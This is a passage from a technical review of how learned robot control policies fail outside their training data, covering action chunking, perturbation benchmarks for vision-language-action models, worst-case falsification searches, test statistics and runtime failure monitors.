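In the plant x⁺ = ±2x + u, the learner does not know the sign. A smooth response u = kx multiplies small deviations by k + 2 or k − 2, and at least one of these has magnitude 2 or more. A policy that alternates between −2x and 2x reaches zero within two steps for either sign. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the last step. A policy can also choose between the two actions at random with equal probability, so that at each step the deviation either vanishes or quadruples.

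Some popular robotics designs share these features. A diffusion policy produces an action by removing noise from random numbers in stages, so its randomness can differ from state to state. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions and carries them out without looking at the state in between, did better still and avoided exponential growth in error.

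Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why chunking works. Suppose a policy has learned the response that suits plant 1, but the real plant is plant 2. If the policy chooses a new action at every step, it multiplies x₁ by −2.3 each time. If it instead plans 20 actions at once, the first still makes the deviation 2.3 times larger, but the remaining 19 are zero, because on plant 1 the state would already have reached the target. During those 19 steps, plant 2 shrinks the deviation without any control, and about 35% of the original is left when the policy next observes the state.

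Zhang and colleagues prove that if the plant is stable without control and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the run. Each plan must come from a loop that is stable in the policy's implied model of the plant, but that model need not be accurate. The robot must also carry out the whole chunk. If it plans 20 actions and uses only the first, the error can again grow with the length of the run.

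Chunking is the wrong remedy for an unstable plant because deviations grow when they aren't corrected. In the made-up example, an uncorrected deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.58 in ten steps. Many robot arms avoid this problem because their policies output target positions, which a fast conventional controller tracks. The policy then acts on a stable system, even if the arm alone is unstable.

For unstable plants, the remaining option is to change the training data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning suffices if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction and the expert's loop is stable. The bound on the deployed policy's error then grows only in proportion to T. Zhang and colleagues obtain useful spread by adding random noise to the expert's commands as the plant executes them, while recording the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the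 plant furthest off course in the directions in which the loop amplifies errors, so the expert demonstrates corrections in those directions.

Some runs should stay free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the path the policy will later have to follow. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, strong enough noise worked about as well as methods like DAgger that collect data in several rounds.

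Weak noise can leave s arbitrary. If the example's recordings start within |x| ≤ 1 and the noise never exceeds 0.5, the expert's loop keeps the state within that range.

### High average scores that hide bad runs

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the states it reaches itself, which removes one cause of compounding error. But it usually measures a policy by its average score, which can be high even if a few runs never recover.

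Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for such runs in two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They compared deep networks with small networks and short formulas. They used an optimisation program to look for the starting states with the worst total scores, then confirmed many of the results with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true values, so rounding cannot produce a false result.

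One published formula for controlling the pendulum scored −150 on average, where 0 is perfect, and the deep network scored −149. When the researchers switched to another standard method of simulating the same physics, the formula's average fell to −703, while the network's was −138. The formula kept the pendulum turning in circles from some starting states, and Cyranka and colleagues proved that one such motion repeats exactly every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds. They also proved that similar cycles exist with much smaller time steps, which follow the real physics more closely, so coarse simulation does not explain the cycles.

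One of their own formulas had a proven cycle even in the simulator used for training, where its 200-step runs scored −207 on average. Their search also found a 1,000-step run that scored −9,869.6, which is the score for a pendulum that hangs motionless throughout. Their formulas command zero torque in that state.

The deep networks did better but could still fail. On the pendulum, the search found no stable cycles for the network. On the cart, Cyranka and colleagues proved that the network has cycles, but only small wobbles near the upright position. With the time step halved, the search found runs in which the cart kept gaining speed, even though the average score over 100 runs was high and varied little. Cyranka and colleagues could not prove the scores of these runs because the ranges widened too much as they passed through the network. They conclude that simpler controllers are less robust,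 which is a broad claim to base on two small plants, but their results do count against assuming that a short formula is safer because a person can read it.

*Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2022) describes how training can select an unstable policy. A policy is often trained on many versions of a plant, whose stability limits differ. In one of the paper's examples, the policy's slope must stay below 1 for one version and below 0.05 for another, whose response to commands is 20 times stronger. A slope of 0.5 is stable on the first version but unstable on the second. Training will still select this slope if it raises the average score.

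The test used a simulated peg that had to touch surfaces of varying stiffness with a set force. The share of test runs that ended in a clear error, mostly oscillation or drift, rose from 0.06% after 5,000 training episodes to 0.85% after 9,000. Even at the higher rate, 100 test runs would show no such error about 43% of the time. Part of the drift arose because training episodes lasted only eight seconds, so a policy could earn full reward by holding the peg near the goal for that long, even if the control loop would eventually settle elsewhere.

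Song and colleagues then took the policy from episode 5,000, when bad runs were still very rare, and changed the plant's parameters, most by up to 50% and the surface stiffness by up to 100%. Most runs now missed the required accuracy. A version trained with a stability constraint, which had scored similarly before the changes, kept its accuracy in nearly all of 8,000 runs. These results come from one task, and the researchers did not establish how common the problem is.

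### From training error to error in use

Training error can support a guarantee if the reader also knows how the learned loop treats deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the loop formed by the plant and the learned policy satisfies the stability inequality above, the error in use is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the total error on the expert's states. For a loop like the expert's in the example, C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so the factor is 6. With ρ = 0.99 it is 300, and as ρ approaches 1 it grows without limit. The training error contains no information about ρ. A reader who has only that number therefore cannot say whether an error of 0.001 will stay harmless or end in a crash, and collecting more of the same data to halve it may gain only a few steps. In a loop that doubles deviations, it gains one.

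An engineer with a model of the plant can estimate the amplification along a simulated run. Near any state on the run, a small deviation δ changes according to

δ⁺ ≈ (A + BK)δ + Be,

where A and B are the plant's slopes with respect to state and action, K is the policy's slope and e is a further small action error. Zhang and colleagues use this approximation to study the expert's loop, and it works equally well with the learned policy's slope. Multiplying the matrices A + BK from successive steps shows how much of an early error remains later.

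The result holds only near the simulated run. In the example with s = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5 at every step inside the training data and 2 beyond x = 1. A run that stays inside the data shows only that small errors shrink and doesn't reveal the escape point, so some simulated runs have to start outside the data.

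## Testing the policy just outside its data

The tester cannot tell from the training data which starting points outside it are worth trying, so they work outwards from the edge to find where the policy begins to succeed less often.

### Mapping the edge

The tester begins by listing everything that can vary. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) group variations by where they enter the control loop: the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joints, the commands sent to the motors, and the physical scene. The list is shorter for a policy without cameras or instructions, but almost every list should include load, friction, starting state, sensor bias and delay.

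Next, the tester maps what the training data cover, both for each quantity and for each pair of quantities, since two values that are each common in the data may never appear together. If a robot arm's operators always slowed down for heavy loads, a plot of load against speed shows an empty corner where both are high. For images, the tester instead labels each recording with details such as the lamp, table and camera position.

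The first runs use familiar conditions, with all the test software in place and every change set to zero. If the policy succeeds less often than in the ordinary test, the test software is the cause.

The tester then changes one quantity at a time in small steps, starting inside the data and continuing past its edge in both directions. Every step uses the same starting positions and random seeds. When success drops between two steps, the tester locates the drop by repeatedly halving the gap between them. In the made-up example with s = 0.5, where a start at 1.4 recovers and one at 1.6 escapes, five more runs place the boundary between 1.494 and 1.5.

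It helps to record how long each run takes to recover, as well as whether it succeeds. In the example, a run starting at 1.4 returns to the training range after three steps, one starting at 1.49 after six, and one starting at 1.499 after nine. Recovery takes longer even though every run still succeeds, so recovery times can indicate a nearby edge before the tester crosses it.

Pairs come last because there are so many. Ten quantities at three strengths each make 30 single tests but 405 tests of pairs. At 20 runs per test and two minutes per run, the pairs would occupy a physical robot for 270 hours. A tester who cannot run them all can start with pairs whose extreme values do not appear together in the data, then move to pairs in which each change lowered success on its own.

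One overall score cannot replace this map. Suppose a policy succeeds in 99% of runs inside its data and 20% of runs just outside. If 1% of the test runs fall outside, the overall score is 98%. If 10% of the runs in daily use fall outside, the success rate drops to 91%, and most of the failures come from conditions that made up only 1% of the test.

### What perturbation benchmarks found

Several research groups have tested VLAs this way, mostly on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran ten models under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates, in per cent, for three of them:

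| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 50.3 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 59.1 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 25.3 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 34.3 | 70.4 |

Some of the changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera could rotate 15° to 75° around the scene or move back to twice its original distance. The starting joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (about 6° to 29°). Because the scores pool changes of such different sizes, they show that an edge exists but not where it is.

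Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, came closer to locating the point where performance drops for π0.5, the successor to π0. They moved the camera that faces the arm by small, medium and large amounts, the largest up to 15 cm and 60°. The success rates were 92.4%, 72.2% and 45.0%, respectively. On the longest tasks alone they were 85.6%, 46.8% and 14.6%, so performance on those tasks dropped much earlier than the average over all tasks suggests. The policy was even more sensitive to the position of the camera on the robot's wrist, where a 3 cm shift could halve the success rate.

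Some models with high scores in the table fail in a different way, by ignoring the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only slightly, so Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. On one of the four groups of tasks, success hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero because the models usually carried on with the original task. In one run the instruction named the butter and the robot picked up the alphabet soup. A monitor that tracks only the arm's movements would have no basis for detecting this error.

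To study pairs of changes, the researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times in each condition. If one change alone leaves 80% of the original success rate and another alone leaves 70%, then independent effects would leave 56% when both occur. The team's measure is negative when the real figure is lower than this, that is, when

s(both) · s(neither) < s(first only) · s(second only),

where s is the success rate. It was consistently negative. Multiplying the results of single tests therefore gives too optimistic an estimate for pairs, at least for this model.

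Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 22 changes at three strengths. Each model made 13,200 runs with a change, each matched to an unchanged run with the same task and random seed. Every model's success rate fell by at least 34 percentage points. CogACT fell from 94.00% to 58.33% and AVA-VLA from 95.00% to 49.67%, which reverses their ranking.

AVA-VLA's lead under unchanged conditions is only two runs, with 200 runs per model, and could easily be chance, so the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The ordinary test could not separate the two models, but their scores differed by almost nine points under the changed conditions.

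Tests at three strengths of disturbance showed that success rates can fall gradually or abruptly. Under mild, medium and strong motion blur, π0.5 kept 67%, 36% and 0.5% of its success rate on unchanged inputs. When the instruction contained distracting content, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% even at the mildest setting, while five other models kept 60% to 73%. Increasing a disturbance gradually therefore doesn't reveal a decline before failure if the mildest setting already makes the policy fail.

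LIBERO-Plus also included instructions with irrelevant additions, yet OpenVLA-OFT performed well overall on the benchmark's reworded instructions. Tests with similar names can evidently give very different results, depending on exactly how the instructions are worded and perhaps on the software around the model.

In LIBERO-MOR, a model called TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its success rate at all three strengths of blur. This is puzzling because, if blur caused the loss, stronger blur would normally lower success more. Mild blur may already remove the detail the model needs, or something else about the changed runs may lower success. Running the blur software with its strength set to zero would help distinguish these explanations.

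Delayed commands did more damage than dropped ones in every model. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a one-step delay brought the expert's loop to the edge of instability.

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the commands. π0 succeeded in 52.4% of runs when the noise was 2.5% of the largest allowed value, and failed completely at 5%. They attribute the collapse to compounding error and call actions the most fragile part of the system. In LIBERO-MOR, however, models kept more of their success under changes to the commands (61% on average) than under changes to images, instructions or joint readings (54% to 56%).

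The two findings are hard to compare because they have no common scale of severity. Guo and colleagues express every noise as a percentage of its largest allowed value, but 5% of a motor command and 5% of a pixel's brightness need not be equally harmful. A ranking of fragile parts therefore depends on how large a change the tester chose for each. For a particular robot, the size of each change should be based on measurements, such as how far its camera mount slips in a month.

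### Newer models and small repairs

The models with the worst scores in LIBERO-Plus already have successors. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5, compared with 53.6% for π0 in the original LIBERO-Plus paper. With a changed starting pose, π0.5 scores 76.6% and π0 scores 6.0%. Both models ran on the final version of the benchmark. Fei and colleagues had removed tasks that all or most of their models solved from that version, so the scores probably understate success under a typical change.

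A policy can also score low while keeping its skill. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that a new camera position mainly distorts the output of the network's image-processing part, while the part that plans movements still works. To test this, they froze π0.5 and added a correction that rescales and shifts each visual feature. The correction has about 4,000 adjustable numbers, compared with more than three billion in the model, and it raised the success rate from new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger correction inside the image-processing part raised it to 90.8%.

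This is good evidence that much of the camera problem is shallow, but weaker evidence that the policy is safe to use. The correction needs one demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint, so someone must first notice that the camera has moved, which nobody does in a silent failure. Heo and colleagues avoid new demonstrations by using a second network to redraw each image as the original camera would have seen it. Averaged over their three camera shifts, this raised π0.5 from 69.9% to 94.5%, but the method requires knowing where the camera now is.

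Repairs also tend to help only with the changes they target. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, instructions and image noise. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success under changes to the arm's starting pose, which the new data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Guo and colleagues tested an existing method that edits distracting regions out of the images. It raised success by an average of 4 points under visual changes but did not improve it under other kinds of change.

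Retraining a policy to fix one weakness can make it worse elsewhere. When Heo and colleagues retrained π0.5 on new viewpoints for a single task, its success from new viewpoints fell on the other nine tasks. After any retraining, the earlier results on where the policy starts to fail are out of date, so the tester has to repeat the runs, including those for changes that the retraining did not target.

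### Results on physical robots

Tests on physical robots are much smaller, but they show the same weakness. Heo and colleagues trained π0.5 on four tasks with a Franka arm, using 20 demonstrations of each, and then replaced one of the two camera views with a view from another position. The success rate fell on every task. The arm still moved close to the right object or destination, so the run looked normal until the last few centimetres, where the arm missed the grasp or the placement.

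On a physical robot arm, under four kinds of change, Guo and colleagues compared π0 with a version they had trained to withstand disturbances. With 25 demonstrations, that version's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher. Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations to 100 narrowed the gap to 30 points, but π0 had stopped improving by then.

Tsagkas and colleagues tested familiar skills and objects in new combinations. They taught a small arm two skills, each on a different object, for example rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm, and then swapped the objects. They scored each run out of three, with one point each for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task. Over four such scenarios, the policy π0.5 earned 95.8% of the points on the pairs it had learned and 38.2% on the swapped ones.

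The policy usually chose the right object but then performed the skill paired with that object in training. When asked to rotate the banana, for example, it moved the banana back. Every part of that behaviour occurred in the demonstrations, so a check for unfamiliar objects or unusual movements would probably miss the error.

The researchers' design, which locates the object and chooses the skill in separate stages, scored 91.7% on swapped pairs, so the swap could be learned from the same 16 demonstrations per pair. The design coped poorly with another kind of novelty. When the camera moved in simulation, its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8%.

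### Searching for the worst case

Random tests can easily miss a narrow region of failure, so engineers also search for failures deliberately, as Cyranka and colleagues did with controllers for the pendulum and the cart. In this search, called falsification, engineers define a measure of how close a run came to failing, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle or the time taken to recover, and an optimisation program adjusts the test conditions to bring runs closer to failure.

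In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) developed a search for the least sensor noise that can lead from a given starting state to an unsafe one. It works for policies that choose from a short list of actions. At each state, a program for analysing neural networks finds how much noise it takes to make the policy choose each action on the list, which is zero for an action the policy would choose anyway.

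The search builds a tree of possible runs from these choices and always extends the branch that needs the least noise. The first branch to reach an unsafe state therefore gives the minimum noise needed to reach one, because the search would have extended any branch that needed less noise earlier. This minimum is accurate to 0.01% of the sensor range. If the noise stays below it, every run from that start is safe up to a chosen length.

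For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, Krish and colleagues found that noise of 0.63% of each sensor's range, or about 2° for an angle, could lead to a collision. In a task where one aircraft rejoins another in formation, the least noise they found that caused a failure was 7.1%, equivalent to less than 100 feet of position error. The paper's headline figure of under 1% therefore does not apply to all four systems they tested.

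These minima apply only to the situations from which the team ran the search. To choose those situations for ACAS Xu, they compared random sampling with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick the next trial. On average, random sampling needed more than 200 searches to get close to the lowest noise level, while Bayesian optimisation needed about 110. Bayesian optimisation often got no lower than 0.65% because the true minimum lay in an area where the results changed abruptly.

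A test may find no failures because its search is weak. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, Krish and colleagues' method found a failure at 1.6% noise, and a method that trains a second network to choose the noise found one at 1.65%. Two earlier attack methods, which use rules or predictions to decide when to disturb the sensors, found none until the noise reached 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on those two would have thought the controller could tolerate about eight times as much noise as it really could.

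Worst-case noise also differs from ordinary noise. None of the unsafe runs came from a single bad reading, and most of those in the two aircraft tasks needed noise on more than three quarters of their steps. Independent random errors would rarely combine in that way. But a badly calibrated sensor might produce a steady error in one direction, and an attacker could choose every reading. The tester should give a worst-case failure more weight if something in the real system could cause it.

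The method does not apply directly to policies with continuous commands, because the tree would need infinitely many branches. Krish and colleagues replayed the harmful noise for the formation task on a version with continuous commands. The aircraft came close to the collision distance, but none collided. This does not show that the continuous version is safer, since a search designed for it might find other noise that causes collisions.

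Other searches do handle continuous commands. In a case study on automated lane keeping, a search using a network-analysis program found failures in three neural controllers within minutes, even though they performed as well in normal driving as a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step. The search accounted for the controller's ability to sense the road ahead, which excluded some impossible situations and so reduced false alarms.

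### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a policy succeeds in all of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 20 successes in 20 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%, so a policy that fails one time in eight could plausibly have produced this record. One failure in the 20 trials raises the limit to about 22%. Heo and colleagues ran ten physical trials per task, and even if all ten succeed, the limit is 26%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

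Finding the edge requires comparing success rates between conditions, which takes even more runs. Suppose a policy succeeds in nine of ten runs with the usual camera position and six of ten with a new one. Even if it were equally reliable in both positions, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. A tester needs about 140 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 85%. Using the same starts and random seeds in both conditions can reduce this number, because differences between easy and hard starts then cancel out.

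Testing many conditions also creates false edges. If the true failure rate is 5% everywhere and the tester makes 20 runs in each of 30 conditions, about two conditions will show three or more failures by chance. The tester can guard against this by repeating the suspicious conditions with new runs before drawing the edge there.

The formula applies only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions in question, which rules out results from a worst-case search, since it picks conditions that look dangerous. A limit for one set of conditions also does not extend to another. In the example with s = 0.5, a thousand random starts within |x| ≤ 1 would all succeed and put the failure rate for such starts below 0.3%, but every run that starts at 1.6 would still fail.

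## Choosing an alarm that fires before the failure

No test programme covers every condition a policy will meet, so engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the policy as it runs and raises an alarm. The policy outputs only an action. In the example with s = 0.5, it outputs −0.7 both at x = 0.7, where that action is correct, and at x = 1.6, where it is too weak.

With an actuator that can push no harder than 1, an alarm in the run from 1.6 must come by step 2, while the plant can still recover. Four simple monitors would fire at these times:

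| Alarm condition | Run from 1.6 (fails) | Run from 1.4 (recovers) |
|---|---|---|
| Command outside ±1 | Step 6, at x = 7.9 | Never |
| Command changes sign | Step 4, at x = 3.1 | Never |
| State further from the target than one step earlier | Step 1, at x = 1.7 | Never |
| State outside the training range | Step 0 | Step 0 |

Both checks on the command fire too late. The check on the training range fires early enough, but it also interrupts the run that would have recovered. Only the check on progress fires before the failure and lets the other run continue. Progress is easy to check here, though, because the state is known exactly and the distance from the target should shrink at every step. A robot folding a towel has no such simple measure of progress.

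### Confidence read from the policy

Some networks attach a probability to each answer, but that probability can be badly misleading. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray that leads away from its data. Far enough along a ray, the network's outputs change linearly, so the gap between the highest class score and the rest normally keeps growing. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities turns a large gap into near certainty. With two classes, a gap of 5 already gives 99.3%. The theorem concerns inputs very far from the data, so it does not establish how confidence behaves just outside the data.

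OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with seven billion parameters, also assigns a probability to each possible value, called a token, when it chooses a component of its action. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the model's confidence that it would complete the task. This confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that, for example, 80% of runs with 80% confidence succeed. To measure calibration error, they sorted runs by confidence into groups of equal size and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate.

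Averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction cut this error by more than 20% on average. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress, which limits its use for judging risk before the arm moves.

A calibrated confidence can still be useless as an alarm. As Zollo and Zemel point out, a policy that reports its average success rate before every run has a calibration error of zero. An alarm needs a score that differs between runs that fail and runs that succeed. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for guessing.

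*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) computed four scores from OpenVLA's token probabilities on ten long LIBERO tasks. The scores had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.54, so the probabilities carried almost no information about failure. On π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that also outputs tokens, the same scores had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69.

### Novel inputs and undecided actions

Many monitors measure how unfamiliar the input is. One common method, random network distillation, compares the outputs of two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on inputs from successful runs. The second network was not trained on unfamiliar inputs, so its outputs on them differ from the first's. The size of the difference is the novelty score.

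Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared this score with several others in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), using a framework called FAIL-Detect. The most consistent score came from a network that learns to turn inputs from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The network tends to place unfamiliar inputs far from the centre of that distribution.

Policies often cope with unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor should not treat every unfamiliar run as a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a monitor designed to give a higher score to a familiar run that fails than to an unfamiliar run that succeeds. Novelty alone often cannot do this. In a task where the policy pushes a T-shaped block, the novelty score raised its alarms, on average, after only 2% of the longest allowed run. It was flagging nearly everything,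 and its accuracy was 55% when catching failures and leaving successes alone were weighted equally.

FIPER therefore also measures how uncertain the policy's output is. The policies it monitors generate plans by random sampling, so FIPER can draw a batch of plans for the same input and compute their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few clusters and high when they are spread over many different motions. Variance would be a worse measure because it can be large even when the plans are good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, for example, good plans form two tight clusters that lie far apart. FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the last few decisions and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

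Across three simulated and two physical tasks, this rule caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either sign appeared caught every failure, but only 5% of successful runs passed without an alarm. These figures are probably a little optimistic, since the researchers chose each method's settings using results from the same five tasks.

Because FIPER's rule requires both signs, it misses failures in which the policy's plans are consistent but wrong. The policy in the made-up example has no randomness, so its plans never scatter and the rule would never fire. The rule may also miss failures like that of the robot that picked up the soup when asked for the butter, since the scene was familiar and nothing suggests that the plans scattered.

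### Setting the threshold

Every score needs a threshold above which the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets it using only successful runs. *ActProbe* uses a simple version:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Note the highest score that each run reached.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α and use score number k in the sorted list as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

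With 50 runs and α = 0.05, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

Small samples limit how low a false alarm rate the formula can guarantee. With fewer than 19 runs and α = 0.05, k is larger than n, so the list has no kth score. FIPER used ten successful runs for each physical task, which is too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below about 9%.

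Taking the highest score of each run is essential because any of the run's many steps could set off the alarm. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) instead set the threshold at the level that 5% of individual steps exceeded. With that threshold, even the monitor that gave the fewest warnings averaged 3.32 per episode on unaltered images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such episodes, but a monitor that interrupts an average episode three times is hard to use.

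Scores often rise and fall during a run, for instance when the gripper closes, so a single threshold may be too loose at one moment and too tight at another. Xu et al. and Gu et al. use a threshold that changes with time, set at each moment to the average score of successful runs plus a margin. They make the margin wide enough for a share 1 − α of successful runs to stay below the threshold from start to finish, so the guarantee about false alarms still covers the whole run.

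FIPER got its best results by setting a separate threshold at each moment, which lacks that guarantee. Compared with a threshold that has it, the alarm came earlier (after 30% of the longest allowed run instead of 47%) and caught more failures (91% instead of 72%). However, only 65% of successful runs finished without a false alarm, down from 84%.

Conformal calibration limits the false alarm rate but doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch failures. A monitor that scored runs at random would meet the same limit, and with α = 0.05 it would catch about 5% of failures. The limit also depends on new runs coming from the same conditions as the calibration runs, but monitors matter most when conditions have changed.

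Xu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot that folded a red towel or wiped up a spill. For the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. For the spill task, they supplied a green towel after training with only white and grey ones. Most of the scores became much less accurate with thresholds set under familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an operator who didn't expect the change wouldn't have those runs.

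In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well when the camera moved up 10 cm during the run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the successful runs flagged on the real robot deserved the alarm because the robot was slow or jerky. Even if so, an operator can't tell which runs need help when the monitor flags almost every run.

### Whether the actions carry a signal

A monitor that reads only the actions would be convenient because it needs no access to the network or the camera. The evidence for such monitors conflicts. Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. At each step they also jittered the image slightly and measured how much the resulting actions differed. This score had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. Gu and colleagues sampled ten actions per step from OpenVLA, and the spread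 of those actions had an AUROC of 0.63 on tasks included in the monitor's training and 0.65 on new ones. In *ActProbe*, a monitor that reads actions scored 0.76 and 0.74 for OpenVLA, using only the first quarter of each run.

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers compared. Mahato and Ren looked only at failed runs and tested whether the last 15 steps before the failure scored higher than earlier steps. A policy that was equally uncertain throughout a run would get 0.5 on that test, even if its failed runs were easy to tell from successful ones. The other two teams compared failed runs with successful ones.

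The monitors also measure different things. Jittering the image tests how sensitive the policy is at one moment. ActProbe tracks the size of the commands and how much each new plan differs from the previous one, and it learns from failed runs which patterns matter. It also receives the elapsed time and a description of the task. For GR00T, another VLA, adding the description raised ActProbe's score in all five groups of tasks, by 0.5 to 19.5 points out of 100, so part of its success comes from information other than the actions.

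How well an alarm works also depends on the policy's design. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, includes a check called STAC that compares successive plans where they overlap in time. When Gu and colleagues tried STAC on the same LIBERO tasks with two policies, it scored at least 0.83 for π0-FAST and below 0.5 for π0.

Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, found similar contrasts between three smaller simulated policies, using a toolkit called SafeContract. Jerk, a measure of abrupt motion, had an AUROC of 0.88 for a policy that chooses among discrete motion codes and 0.41 for a diffusion policy, whose motions are smooth even when they are wrong. The share of commands that changed sign predicted failure well for all three policies (0.79 to 0.93). Speed-limit breaches predicted it poorly (0.41 to 0.69), although speed checks are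 a common safety measure in robot software. A policy that controlled two arms broke its limits an average of 37 times per episode, with little difference between successes and failures. Speed limits can still protect people and machinery.

The good result for sign changes does not show that they give an early warning, because Gupta calculated each score over a whole episode, including whatever the robot did after the task had gone wrong. A robot that moves back and forth until time runs out will accumulate many sign changes, most of them too late to help. The tests were also simulations run by a single independent researcher, and they did not include OpenVLA or π0.

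### Reading the network's internal activations

A network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, may contain more information than its final action. Mahato and Ren trained a linear classifier on the activations of one OpenVLA layer. The classifier scored 0.972 on the same test where action disagreement had scored 0.496.

Several things make that figure less impressive. The classifier's training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed. Averaged over all sensitivity settings, only about 35% of the steps it flagged were within the 15-step window. And if the software had logged no event such as a dropped object, it counted the failure from the moment the episode timed out, so elapsed time alone would have been enough to identify the last 15 steps of those episodes.

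When Mahato and Ren shifted the image sideways instead of covering part of it, the same classifier scored 0.689. The signal therefore reflects more than the black rectangle, but it is much weaker under a disturbance that the classifier was not trained on. It is puzzling that no episode failed when the researchers altered the colours, since 43 of 100 had failed with the colours unaltered.

The monitor by Gu and colleagues, also called SAFE, is trained on successful and failed runs from many tasks and then scores runs on new tasks. Its average AUROC on new tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. One version adds up its score over the run, and failed runs usually last longer, so some of its accuracy may come from run length alone. A version without the running total did about as well, but it has a memory and could in principle count steps too.

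*ActProbe* retested SAFE using only the first quarter of each run. For OpenVLA, SAFE scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and ActProbe scored 0.76, but on new tasks SAFE scored 0.68 and ActProbe 0.74. The paper suggests that activations mix the robot's behaviour with the look of the scene, so a monitor trained on them may partly memorise the scenes. If so, activations are the better choice for a robot that repeats a fixed set of tasks.

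None of the three monitors tested did well on a physical humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. Over 24 runs, ActProbe gave the right verdict 11 times, SAFE five times and a simplified STAC once. The better of two fixed strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right at least 12 times. The test was severe because ActProbe and the policy were both trained in simulation and used on the robot without further training, but many engineers would want to use such a monitor in this situation.

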